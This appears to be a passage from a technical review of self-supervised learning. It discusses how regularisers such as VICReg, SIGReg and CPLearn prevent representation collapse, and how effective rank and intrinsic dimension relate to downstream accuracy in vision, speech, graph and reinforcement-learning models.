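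The formula fits 22 networks of two related designs, all trained with SimSiam, so its coefficients probably won't transfer to other methods. With any non-contrastive method, though, the loss can fall either because the network has become better at matching views or because the embeddings vary less and so are easier to match. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the embeddings or representations.

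## Can a training loss rule collapse out?

A training loss can include a penalty for embeddings that vary too little, so that a collapsed network has a high loss. The strength of this guarantee depends on which property of the embeddings the penalty measures and how accurately that property can be estimated from a batch of a few hundred images.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, work with correlations between embedding coordinates. They embed two views, A and B, of every picture b in a batch, subtract each coordinate's batch mean, and compute

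$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\,z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}},\qquad L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2$$

The diagonal term blocks complete collapse. The loss divides each coordinate by its size, so shrinking a coordinate gains nothing. If only noise remains in a coordinate, the two views no longer correlate and the coordinate adds a penalty of 1. The off-diagonal term penalises coordinates that repeat each other. With both terms, a ResNet-50 reached 71.4% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs. The diagonal term alone gave 57.3%, and the off-diagonal term alone gave 0.1%, which is chance level, because noise that is unrelated across coordinates satisfies it.

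Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, control the amount of variation separately. Their loss has an invariance term, the squared distance between the two views' embeddings, and two terms that act on each batch of embeddings Z:

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+0.0001}\big),\qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}C(Z)_{ij}^2$$

z^j is coordinate j across the batch, and C(Z) is now the batch covariance matrix. The variance term v blocks complete collapse by keeping every coordinate's standard deviation at 1 or above. The covariance term c blocks dimensional collapse caused by redundant coordinates. Four embeddings with two outputs each show why the method needs both terms. In the last three, x is a standard Gaussian variable.

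| Embedding | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs constant | 0.99 | 0 |
| x and a copy of x | 0 | 1 |
| x and an independent Gaussian variable | 0 | 0 |
| x and (x² − 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 |

The variance term does not penalise the duplicated coordinate. The coordinates in Hua and colleagues' network with batch normalisation were nearly duplicates. If all 8,192 outputs of a VICReg network were copies of one another, the variance term would be zero, but the covariance term would be 8,191.

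Neither term detects the last embedding, whose second output depends entirely on the first. Bardes and colleagues address this with a nonlinear projector, which expands the representation from 2,048 numbers to 8,192. Decorrelating these outputs, which are nonlinear functions of the representation, also reduces nonlinear dependence between the representation's coordinates but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

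The variance term uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance becomes too small near collapse. For a coordinate with standard deviation s, the derivative of the variance with respect to s is 2s, which is 0.02 at s = 0.01. The derivative of the square root in the formula is 0.71 there. Both derivatives are zero at s = 0, so a perfectly constant output is still a stationary point, but a small disturbance is enough to escape it.

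Batch size limits how low the covariance term can go. Bardes and colleagues train on 2,048 pictures at a time, so the covariance matrix of their 8,192 outputs has rank at most 2,047. If every standard deviation is 1, the covariance term can't fall below about 3.0. The outputs can have full rank only over the whole population of pictures, and each batch gives a noisy estimate of how far they are from that solution.

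### SIGReg

*LeJEPA*, by Balestriero and LeCun, replaces these conditions on variances and covariances with a target for the whole distribution: a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), checks this target along one direction at a time:

1. Draw M random unit vectors, about 1,024 by default, and draw new ones at every training step.
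2. Project the N embeddings in the batch onto each vector a, which gives M lists of N numbers.
3. Compare each list with a standard Gaussian using the Epps–Pulley test.
4. Average the M test values.

The test compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random number x is the average of e^{itx} for every t, and it determines the distribution completely. For a standard Gaussian it is e^{−t²/2}, so the test value along direction a is

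$$T(a)=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,it\,a\cdot z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

The published code approximates the integral with 17 points between −5 and 5. For a batch drawn from the target distribution, sampling noise makes the expected value 1.06 at any batch size. If every embedding is zero, the value is 0.41N for N pictures, or 105 for 256 pictures. The duplicated coordinate also raises the expected value, to about 26 for 256 pictures when averaged over all directions. Each of the two outputs looks Gaussian by itself, but their difference is always zero, so projections near the direction of that difference have almost no spread.

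By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions in d dimensions are equal if and only if their projections onto every direction are equal. So if SIGReg's population value, which leaves out sampling noise, is zero along every direction, the embeddings must follow the standard Gaussian. Their covariance is then the identity and their coordinates are independent, which also rules out the last embedding in the table.

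The complete loss is (1 − λ) times a prediction term, which pulls each view towards the average of the picture's larger crops, plus λ times SIGReg. The default λ is 0.05, and the method uses no predictor, stop-gradient or teacher. (LeWorldModel uses the same regulariser for agents.)

### Finite batches and directions

The Cramér–Wold argument applies when there are infinitely many pictures and directions and the SIGReg value is exactly zero. *LeJEPA* shows that a batch of N pictures adds a bias proportional to 1/N. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) points out that, with this bias, the identity covariance need not minimise the expected loss, and *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) finds that the optimum shrinks below it. The effect is small. For Gaussian embeddings with equal variance in all directions, the formula above is smallest at a variance of about 0.98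 for 128 pictures and 0.88 for 16.

SIGReg can also fail to detect missing dimensions in a batch. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions to a random subspace and moved the points within it to minimise SIGReg. With a threshold that accepts 95% of truly Gaussian batches, the test accepted every batch of rank 48 and 90% of those of rank 32.

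Their explanation compares two sources of variation. If the variance lies evenly in r of d directions, the variance of the projections differs from one random direction to the next. The spread of these differences, written as a variance, is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

Even in a healthy batch, sampling noise makes the measured variance fluctuate by about 2/N on the same scale. With d = 64, r = 48 and N = 256, the collapse contributes 0.0101 and the noise 0.0078, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. Increasing the number of directions M doesn't help, because neither number depends on it. Increasing the batch to 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejected the rank-48 batches.

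This experiment is a harsher test than training because it tailors each batch to pass, whereas an encoder has to pass on every batch. The expected SIGReg value is about 1.37 for a Gaussian population of rank 48 and about 1.06 for one of full rank, so training does push towards the missing directions, but weakly. Das and Chaudhari also measured trained encoders. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the participation ratio of 64-dimensional embeddings was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200.

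If the M directions never changed, an encoder could satisfy all of them with very few dimensions. The variance along each direction is one linear condition on the covariance, and a standard result guarantees that M such conditions have a solution of some rank r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ M. For M = 1,024 and any d above 44, some Gaussian of rank 44 or less would pass every test exactly. Drawing new directions at each step prevents this over the course of training.

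*LeJEPA* also proves a bound for a finite set of directions, but the bound assumes that the embeddings have a smooth density in all d dimensions. Embeddings confined to a subspace have no such density, so the bound doesn't cover exact dimensional collapse. It also tightens slowly as directions are added, unless the density is very smooth. For d = 64 and the lowest whole-number smoothness, using 16 times as many directions lowers the bound by only 8%.

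In practice, using too few directions lowers accuracy. In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) trained a small vision transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings on one GPU. With SIGReg, accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower with 128 directions than with 1,024. The gap shrank to 0.3 points on eight GPUs, each with its own random directions. In *KerJEPA*, Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues show that the Epps–Pulley regulariser approximates a kernel-based distance between distributions. Computing such a distance directly covers all directions at once, but the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

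### The weight of the regulariser

Wu and colleagues found in simulations that SIGReg's gradient vanishes as the embeddings collapse. When the embeddings' standard deviation s is near zero, the force on it is proportional to s, so complete collapse is a stationary point. Whether it is stable depends on λ, because the prediction term pulls embeddings towards zero with a force that is also proportional to s. In the published code with a batch size of 128, complete collapse is unstable for any λ above about 0.005, a tenth of the default 0.05, even if the two views have nothing in common. VISReg avoids the vanishing gradient with a separate penalty (1 − s)², whose gradient stays strong as s approaches zero.

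Single directions are more fragile. Let κ_j be the share of direction j's variance that comes from differences between views of the same picture, and κ̄ the average share. Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian and training can only rescale their directions. Das and Chaudhari's approximation of SIGReg then implies that direction j vanishes when roughly

$$\kappa_j-\bar\kappa\;>\;0.48\,\frac{\lambda N}{(1-\lambda)(d+2)}$$

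With λ = 0.05, N = 256 and d = 64, the right-hand side is 0.10. With d = 512 it is 0.013, so a direction only slightly noisier than average would disappear. The same kind of competition occurs in contrastive learning with fixed-length embeddings. This competition may partly explain why LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.7% when the embedding grew from 64 to 1,024 numbers, although larger embeddings change other things too.

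The regulariser also acts only on the embedding, which practitioners discard after training. A deterministic projector can't produce varied embeddings from a constant representation, and a smooth one can't fill d dimensions from fewer than d. A perfect Gaussian embedding of 64 numbers therefore requires the representation to vary in at least 64 dimensions. But a representation with 1,024 coordinates could vary in only those 64.

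Full rank is also weak evidence that embeddings carry useful content. Dinh and Vo construct a case in which the covariance of the embeddings approaches a multiple of the identity while the information the context carries about the target goes to zero. SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, not the relation between a context and its target.

### The VJEPA theorem

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proposes a JEPA that predicts a probability distribution over the target embedding and offers a formal guarantee against collapse. A context encoder with weights θ embeds the visible part of the input, and a target encoder with weights θ' turns the hidden part into a distribution q. The predictor p learns to match q:

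$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(Z_T\mid Z_C,\xi_T)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z_T\mid x_T)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\big]$$

Here Z_C is the context embedding, Z_T is a sample of the target embedding, and ξ_T specifies which part is hidden. By the theorem, a constant context encoder cannot be a global minimum if at least two inputs have different target distributions and the predictor can give different outputs for different contexts.

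The first assumption already includes most of the conclusion. Huang's target encoder is an EMA copy of the context encoder. If the context encoder collapses and stays collapsed, the copy converges to the same weights, all targets become identical, and the theorem no longer applies. That leaves Grill and colleagues' informal argument for BYOL, that discarding information increases a network's loss as long as its targets still vary.

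The loss itself favours collapse if both encoders are free to change. Suppose the target distribution for input x has mean μ(x) and variance s² in one coordinate, and the predictor matches it perfectly. That coordinate then contributes

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,s^2)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(s^2+\mu(x)^2-1-\ln s^2\big)$$

The mean appears only in the penalty βμ²/2, so the loss is lowest when μ is zero for every input. Prediction error can only raise the loss, so the best joint solution gives every input the same target. In Huang's training algorithm as written, the KL term doesn't move training toward or away from this solution, because it depends only on the target encoder's weights, which gradient descent does not update.

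The theorem also needs the unstated assumption that the context carries some information about the target. If the two are independent coin flips, for example, the targets differ but the best prediction ignores the context, so a constant context encoder is optimal. Even when the theorem holds, it excludes only complete collapse, so an encoder that kept a single bit would still be consistent with it.

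### The collapse-proof design

Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, prove a stronger statement about a method called CPLearn. A linear layer with normalisation turns the representation into an embedding of f numbers. The method compares the embedding with c fixed codes, each a random list of +1s and −1s, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities. With p_i and p_i' for the two views of picture i, the loss is

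$$L=-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{c}p_{ij}\ln p'_{ij}\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{c}\frac1c\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}\Big)$$

The β term is lowest when both views put all their probability on the same code, and the second term is lowest when the batch uses all codes equally. Together they reach a minimum of about ln c, which is 6.9 for c = 1,024 codes. A constant output can't reach this minimum. If it spreads its probability equally across the codes, the loss is 6.9 + 6.9β. If it puts all its probability on one code, the second term rises to about 18, a value set by the method's small floor on each probability.

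Sansone and colleagues then prove that if the codes are orthogonal and there are as many codes as embedding coordinates, each embedding at the minimum aligns with one code, up to an error that vanishes as c grows. Since the batch uses all codes equally, the embeddings span all f dimensions, and the matrix of their average products is proportional to the identity. Subtracting the mean removes one direction, which leaves rank f − 1. The projector has only one linear layer, so full rank carries over to the representation.

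These results describe the global minimum for a backbone of unlimited capacity and do not show that gradient descent reaches it. Random codes are only nearly orthogonal, with typical cosines of about 0.02 when f is 2,048. Splitting a batch equally among the codes also requires at least as many pictures as codes, so a batch of 256 can't cover 2,048 codes. This requirement conflicts with the advice to use far more codes than coordinates.

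The ideal solution is also coarse, because all pictures assigned to one code have the same embedding. With 2,048 codes, it can distinguish at most 2,048 groups, or 11 bits per picture. The paper addresses this collapse within clusters by using a larger dictionary, which makes the groups smaller.

### Results against stop-gradient methods

In 2021, Barlow Twins and VICReg both reached 73.2% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, between SimSiam's 71.3% and BYOL's 74.3%. More recent comparisons use vision transformers. The table combines linear-probe results from Wu and colleagues and from Das and Chaudhari for the sizes B (base), L (large) and H (huge). DINO, its successor iBOT and the image model I-JEPA use EMA targets with a stop-gradient. The other methods in the table act on the embedding distribution, including PolarReg, which Das and Chaudhari propose as a replacement for SIGReg.

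| Method | Network | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 400 | 79.8% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H | 300 | 79.3% |
| VISReg | ViT-B | 400 | 75.7% |
| PolarReg | ViT-B | 400 | 76.7% |
| LeJEPA | ViT-L | 100 | 75.6% |
| VISReg | ViT-L | 400 | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 400 | 78.8% |

With the same network and training length, the EMA methods are 1.5 to 4 points ahead. *LeJEPA* reports 79% with a ViT-H, about the same as I-JEPA at that size. On eight smaller datasets with all labels available, a LeJEPA ViT-L trained for 100 epochs averaged 79.5%. An I-JEPA ViT-H trained for 300 epochs averaged 78.5%, and an improved I-JEPA averaged 80.7%.

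The order changes on data unlike ImageNet. Across six datasets that include textures, galaxies and medical images, VISReg with ViT-B averaged 70.2%, while iBOT and DINO averaged about 69.6%. The differences were much larger when Wu and colleagues trained from scratch on difficult data. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few examples, DINO reached 5%, SIGReg 32%, and VISReg 35% with a heavier weight on the shape of the distribution. They attribute DINO's low score to its need for careful tuning, so these results are evidence of robustness to tuning, and a tuned DINO might do much better.

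LeJEPA's loss also predicts accuracy better than SimSiam's, which was a poor predictor by itself. In *LeJEPA*'s experiments, the rank correlation between the training loss and later accuracy was about 0.85, and nearly 0.99 after a correction for λ. SIGReg includes a measure of collapse in the loss, much as Li and colleagues' formula added one to SimSiam's loss after training.

Reports disagree on how much tuning affects results. *LeJEPA* describes its results as stable across settings, but Das and Chaudhari report differences of up to 7.7 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet as λ varies. *IConE* (2026) finds that competing methods perform worse at small batch sizes on medical images.

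### What a full-rank Gaussian can cost

*LeJEPA* justifies the Gaussian target with a worst-case argument. For any embedding with unequal variances, there is a later task on which a regularised linear probe has more bias than it would with equal variances. For predictors that average over nearby points, the Gaussian minimises a bound on the error among distributions with a fixed total variance. Das and Chaudhari object that real tasks aren't worst cases, since natural labels tend to depend on structure already prominent in the data. In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) dispute the worst-case argument, claiming that the uneven density of a Gaussian biases nearest-neighbour predictions and that a uniform distribution on a sphere is a better target.

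On simple data, an encoder can only approximate a wide Gaussian by folding its outputs, as LeWorldModel did in the Two-Room environment. The Gaussian target also conflicts with the prediction term. In a standard Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of picture i have length ρ_i, the prediction term is proportional to the sum of ρ_i²D_i, where D_i measures how much the directions of its views disagree. For example, if two pictures have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4 and the available lengths are 1 and 2, giving the longer vectors to the picture with less disagreement makes the sum 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the opposite choice makes it 1.7. The prediction term therefore shortens the vectors of ambiguous pictures, and Das and Chaudhari found this pattern in trained LeJEPA encoders.

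They tested this drawback by splitting the Gaussian target into three penalties: one for the distribution of lengths, one for the distribution of directions, and one for independence between the two. After 100 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes, SIGReg reached 78.9%, all three penalties together reached 80.0%, and the version without the independence penalty reached 81.0%. Without the independence penalty, the other two still rule out collapse, because if lengths and directions are each distributed as in the Gaussian target, every eigenvalue of the average outer product of the embeddings lies within 2/√d of 1, or within 0.125 for 256 dimensions.

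## Does a higher rank mean a more useful representation?

VICReg and SIGReg push embeddings towards full rank, and many researchers treat a high effective rank as a sign that training went well. Both practices assume that a representation that uses more directions works better on later tasks. A theorem supports part of that assumption, and researchers have tested the rest by comparing trained models.

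### What a linear classifier can do with few directions

A linear probe multiplies the matrix of representations by a weight matrix and adds a constant, and neither operation can create a direction that the representations lack. If the representations have rank R, the probe's predictions P also vary along at most R directions. Garrido and colleagues combine this fact with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which limits how well a matrix of rank R can approximate a target matrix Y. With the column means subtracted from both matrices, the squared error satisfies

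$$\lVert Y-P\rVert_F^2\;\ge\;\sum_{r=R+1}^{C}\sigma_r^2(Y)$$

where C is the number of columns of Y. Suppose the pictures fall evenly into ten classes, and each row of Y has a 1 in the column for the picture's class and zeros elsewhere. After subtracting the means, Y has nine equal non-zero singular values. A representation of rank 3 can match three of them, so no linear probe on it can explain more than a third of the variance in the labels. From rank nine upwards the bound is zero, and further directions can't lower it.

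This bound concerns squared error, which can be large even when accuracy is perfect. For example, an encoder can use just two dimensions to place ten classes at evenly spaced points on a circle. The best linear probe then explains only two ninths of the variance in the labels, yet it always gives the correct class the highest score. The low rank becomes a problem when the outputs are noisy. Ten classes on a circle are 36 degrees apart, but 1,000 classes would be about a third of a degree apart, so a little noise would mix up neighbouring classes.

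Garrido and colleagues also cite Cover's theorem, which gives the chance that a hyperplane through the origin can separate points randomly assigned to two classes. For 100 points in general position, the chance is about 2% in 40 dimensions, 50% in 50 and 98% in 60.

The argument from Cover's theorem treats all directions alike, but a direction can have variance without carrying useful information. Adding 90 outputs of random noise to an encoder with ten useful outputs, all with the same variance, raises the effective rank from 10 to 100. A classifier can then fit its training labels more easily, but its accuracy on new pictures will not improve and will probably fall.

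To link rank to accuracy on new data, Garrido and colleagues make three further assumptions, which they check by experiment. The assumptions are that training accuracy rises and falls with test accuracy, that better embeddings go with better representations, and that a model whose embeddings have a high rank on its training dataset also has a high rank on other datasets. The paper reports correlations above 0.99 in support of the last assumption, but these are between ranks on different datasets and don't involve accuracy.

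### Choosing training settings without labels

For the main experiments in *RankMe* (2023), Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs. They used SimCLR, DINO, VICReg and two variants of these losses, and varied settings such as the temperature, loss weights and learning rate. They then fitted linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

Among models trained with the same method, accuracy generally rose with the effective rank of the embeddings, most clearly for DINO. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, all models scored too similarly to show a relation. On a dataset of car photographs, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank, and a few networks with full-rank embeddings did badly on ImageNet. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it.

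They turned this into a selection rule. They trained networks with several values of one setting and kept the network with the highest effective rank, or the one from the first value to reach the maximum if several tied. For nine settings, they compared this rule with choosing by accuracy on labelled ImageNet pictures. When they measured rank on the embeddings, the networks selected by the rule were 0.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet on average and 1.3 points less accurate in the worst case. They had to adjust the rule when they trained on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals with over 8,000 classes. The projector had 8,192 outputs but could reach a rank of only 2,048, so they capped the rank at what they judged realistic.

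α-ReQ, which prefers a power-law exponent near 1, did worse in the same test. Its choices lost 5.7 points on average, and for VICReg's learning rate it picked a network with 36.2% accuracy when 59.7% was available. On datasets other than ImageNet, α-ReQ beat the effective rank for five of the nine settings, by half a point at most, but two bad choices put its average 1.6 points lower. Garrido and colleagues trace the problem to the power law, which does not fit the spectra of their embeddings.

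Arputharaj and colleagues tested α-ReQ's prediction more directly by comparing 260 published vision models. If an exponent of 1 is best, accuracy should rise with α among models whose α is below 1. They found the reverse on three datasets, with correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365.

LiDAR is meant to address the objection about noise by counting only directions that separate different pictures better than they separate views of the same picture. The strongest independent test of LiDAR in this report is in *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026), which proposes a rival measure, intrinsic dimension, and selects the network with the lowest value. Mordacq and colleagues trained pools of networks with different settings and used each measure to choose one network from every pool. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the chosen networks, in percent.

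| Selection by | VICReg, ResNet-50 | DINO, ViT-S | DINO, ResNet-50 | I-JEPA, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best network in the pool | 37.5 to 69.1 | 48.4 to 69.1 | 57.9 to 68.4 | 49.0 to 66.5 |
| α-ReQ | 53.5 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| Effective rank | 69.1 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| LiDAR | 65.0 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Intrinsic dimension (IdEst) | 65.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 66.4 |

LiDAR did better than the effective rank on two pools, worse on one and the same on one, and both fell about 3 points short of the best network on average. Discounting noise therefore helped little in this test, and LiDAR also requires knowing which augmentations were used in training. Effective rank correctly identified the best VICReg network, but VICReg's loss encourages a high rank, so that pool favours the measure.

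### Speech models

In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) tested effective rank outside vision, on 30 speech models they trained with BEST-RQ. This method hides stretches of audio and trains the network to predict codes that a frozen random projection computes from the hidden parts. The models differed in batch size and in how much audio was hidden (40% to 80%). For each model, they computed the effective rank of all output vectors from about an hour of speech.

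The table gives the correlation between effective rank and the error rate, so a negative number means that models with a higher rank tended to make fewer errors. In the first two rows, the error rate is the share of words the system gets wrong.

| Task | After 50,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| English recognition, same dataset as training | −0.93 | −0.63 |
| Basque recognition | −0.89 | −0.00 |
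| Verifying a speaker's identity | +0.16 | +0.58 |

The training loss correlated only weakly with recognition errors on the English data (−0.18 and −0.30). Rank after 50,000 steps had a correlation of −0.90 with the final English word error rate, so using it to predict performance could save a lot of computing time. Labels allow slightly better predictions, since the word error rate of a briefly trained model had a correlation of 0.95 with its final value.

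The Basque result disappeared because the 30 models converged in performance. By 200,000 steps, the best and the worst differed by only 2.8 points in word error rate. On the speaker task, higher rank went with more errors. Whetten and colleagues note that 90% of the models were within one point of each other on this task, so the correlation may reflect small differences that don't matter much. It may also be real, because the rank of a speech representation can grow through detail about words that does not help to identify the speaker.

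### Comparing models that have little in common

People who download a pretrained model face a harder choice than people tuning their own, because the candidates differ in architecture, width and training method. Arputharaj and colleagues studied this case with 260 models, of which 209 learned from labels, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined both. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's representations on six datasets and used Spearman correlations to compare the models' order by each measure with their order by accuracy. When testing for significance, they resampled whole groups of related models to avoid counting near-identical models as independent evidence.

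The table covers four of their measures. The middle column gives the number of significant correlations in 24 tests, one for each combination of four architecture families and six datasets.

| Measure | Range of correlations, all models | Significant tests within one architecture | Significant datasets, self-supervised models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.09 to 0.46 | 23 positive | 2 of 6, positive |
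| Effective rank divided by width | −0.55 to 0.01 | 1 positive, 8 negative | 3 of 6, positive |
| Stable rank | −0.26 to 0.41 | 15 positive, 1 negative | 6 of 6, positive |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.76 to −0.18 | 16 negative | 5 of 6, negative |

Intrinsic dimension was the only measure with a significant correlation of the same sign on all six datasets, and the study calls it the most reliable. The correlation ranged from −0.76 on flower species to −0.18 on scenes. It remained significant on five of the six datasets after controlling for the number of parameters, but among ResNets it was significant on only two.

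Within an architecture family, effective rank seems to track accuracy better than intrinsic dimension does, but probably in large part because of model size. The larger models in a family tend to be both wider and more accurate, and a wider model can reach a higher rank. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by width, 14 of the 23 significant correlations were no longer significant and eight became significantly negative. Dividing by width may overcorrect, though. In their artificial power-law spectra, the ratio fell as width grew, so wider and more accurate models can get lower scores even if a high rank does no harm. A cleaner test would compare models of equal width.

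Mordacq and colleagues' comparison of 33 pretrained self-supervised and image–text models shows that a higher effective rank doesn't always mean a more accurate model. Effective rank can't exceed the number of outputs. A small DINOv2 vision transformer has 384 outputs and reaches 80.4% on ImageNet, while a VICReg ResNet-50 has 2,048 outputs and reaches 73.0%. The ResNet can exceed the transformer's maximum effective rank by using just a fifth of its dimensions evenly, despite being less accurate. Across all 33 models, the Spearman correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.49 for effective rank and −0.74 for intrinsic dimension.

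### Why a low intrinsic dimension might help

Mordacq and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the error of a classifier trained on N examples shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k), where k is the intrinsic dimension of the representations. Halving the error then takes 4 times as much data if k is 2 and about a million times as much if k is 20.

Their estimator, IdEst, uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. For n points spread over a k-dimensional surface, its length grows like

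$$L(n)\propto n^{(k-1)/k}$$

Quadrupling the number of points n on a curve leaves the length L about the same, while on a two-dimensional sheet it doubles L. If a line fitted to ln L against ln n has slope m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m), so a slope of 0.95 means 20 dimensions. Mordacq and colleagues prefer this method to the TwoNN estimator, which fails on regularly spaced data. If points sit evenly along a curve, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances approaches zero and the estimated dimension goes to infinity.

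During DINO training, Mordacq and colleagues saw the intrinsic dimension fall and the effective rank rise as accuracy improved.

Intrinsic dimension is still a poor way to detect collapse. An encoder that maps all its inputs onto one line has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so the selection rule would rank it above almost any other encoder. The theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the classifier fits its training data, which a badly collapsed encoder makes impossible. Mordacq and colleagues found the measure less informative during the first ten epochs of DINO training, when the representations were still highly constrained.

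### Collapse within categories

An encoder can also separate a few broad kinds of input while losing the differences between inputs of the same kind. Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, call this category-conditional collapse. They turned 57,903 scientific articles into a graph in which each article has text nodes for its claims, method, result and other parts. They trained a JEPA with an EMA target to predict the embedding of one hidden part (the claims, method or result) from the rest of the article.

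The model did well on two common checks. A linear probe identified an article's field, out of 488, with an accuracy of 0.871, and the effective rank of the node vectors was about 18 out of 128. But the model failed the more important test, retrieval. For each of 4,000 articles, Rabby and Auer compared the model's prediction with the corresponding part of every article and ranked the candidates by similarity. They scored the result in bits, where 0 is guessing and 14.38 means the right article always comes first. The model scored 0.00. Averaging the text features of the visible parts, with no training, scored 13.87, so the input contained the information needed to find the right article.

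The loss allows this outcome. Let c be the visible part of the article and t the hidden part:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(c)-g(t)\rVert^2$$

Suppose the target encoder g gives all method nodes the same vector, all result nodes a second vector and all sets of claims a third. The predictor f receives a cue for the type of the hidden part, so it can return the matching vector and reach a loss of zero. An encoder that gives every article its own vectors can also reach zero, because the visible parts nearly identify the article. Rabby and Auer prove that both solutions are global minima, so they can't be told apart by their loss.

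The measurements fit the degenerate solution. Three distinct vectors span only two directions around their mean, and the model's predictions had an effective rank of 1.9. Differences between node types accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the trained representations, and differences between articles for 0.39%. In frozen text features, node types accounted for 0.40% and articles for 86%, though those features came from a different text encoder than the one used for the model's inputs.

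Effective rank could still be high because it ignores scale. The mean of the candidate vectors was 37.6 times as long as their typical distance from it, so a rank of 18 described tiny variations around a nearly constant vector. The probe probably succeeded because a linear classifier can magnify weak directions with large weights, and it may have predicted the field from the remaining 0.39%. Retrieval by similarity has no such weights, and it also depends on the predictions, which had collapsed further than the representations. Rabby and Auer suggest that the probe succeeded because the field labels overlap with the node types, but an article's claims, method and result all have the same field, so the type alone can't determine it.

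Rabby and Auer then tested 20 combinations of loss and method of building the target. Probe accuracy ranged from 0.755 to 0.960, and effective rank, now measured on the pooled vector for each part, ranged from 1.8 to 13.9. They report no accompanying change in retrieval but omit the scores because these early runs ranked each prediction only against others in its batch. In a smaller grid of seven combinations, scored against the whole corpus, every model recovered zero bits, while probe accuracy ranged from 0.604 to 0.964. In the larger grid, the six models with the highest probe accuracy all had an effective rank of 2.2 or less, while the two with a rank above 10 had accuracies of only 0.81 and 0.82.

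The pooled rank did indicate collapse in most of these runs. It stayed below 5 out of 128 in 18 of the 20 combinations, a level that Rabby and Auer label as collapsed. The mismatch between healthy check results and failed retrieval is therefore clearest for the node vectors and for the two combinations with a pooled rank above 10.

In a later version of the pipeline, retrieval worked with a contrastive loss, which recovered 14.36 bits. Replacing only that loss with squared-distance prediction reduced the score to 0.31 bits, even though the training loss fell to about 10⁻²⁵. Some contrastive losses in the earlier grid had recovered nothing, so another difference between the two versions must matter too. It may be the learning-rate schedule, since changing that alone moved one result by 1.3 bits. These results come from one corpus, and ordinary keyword search nearly solves the task. The implementation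 tested also scored well below the original Graph-JEPA on one standard benchmark (0.686 against 0.874), so the failure may not carry over to the published method.

### Very low ranks and moderate ranks

A very low rank is worth investigating in any self-supervised model trained on varied data. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, every network that performed well had a high rank compared with others trained by the same method, and in the graph study, retrieval failed completely when the pooled rank was near 2. The exceptions are cases where a low rank is expected, such as when the environment has only two moving parts or the model is a classifier trained on ten labels.

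Differences among moderate ranks mean much less. If one published model has an effective rank of 400 and another has 600, the gap may come from their widths, architectures or training objectives, so it gives little reason to prefer either. If two runs use the same method and network and are measured at the same layer, a higher rank is modest evidence that a run is better. That evidence is weaker still when the runs perform almost equally well, as the speech models did on Basque.

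## Why do reinforcement-learning agents lose feature rank, and does it hurt them?

Self-supervised methods usually train on a fixed dataset, and their task stays the same. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting, so as its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) improves, it meets new situations, such as the second level of a game. Its training targets also change, because the reward that follows an action depends on how well the agent plays afterwards.

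The agent also builds its value targets partly from its own estimates of the value of later steps (bootstrapping). Errors in those estimates therefore carry into the targets, whereas a classifier's errors don't change the labels it trains on. If the agent overestimates the value of the next step by 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its target for the present step is 9.9 too high.

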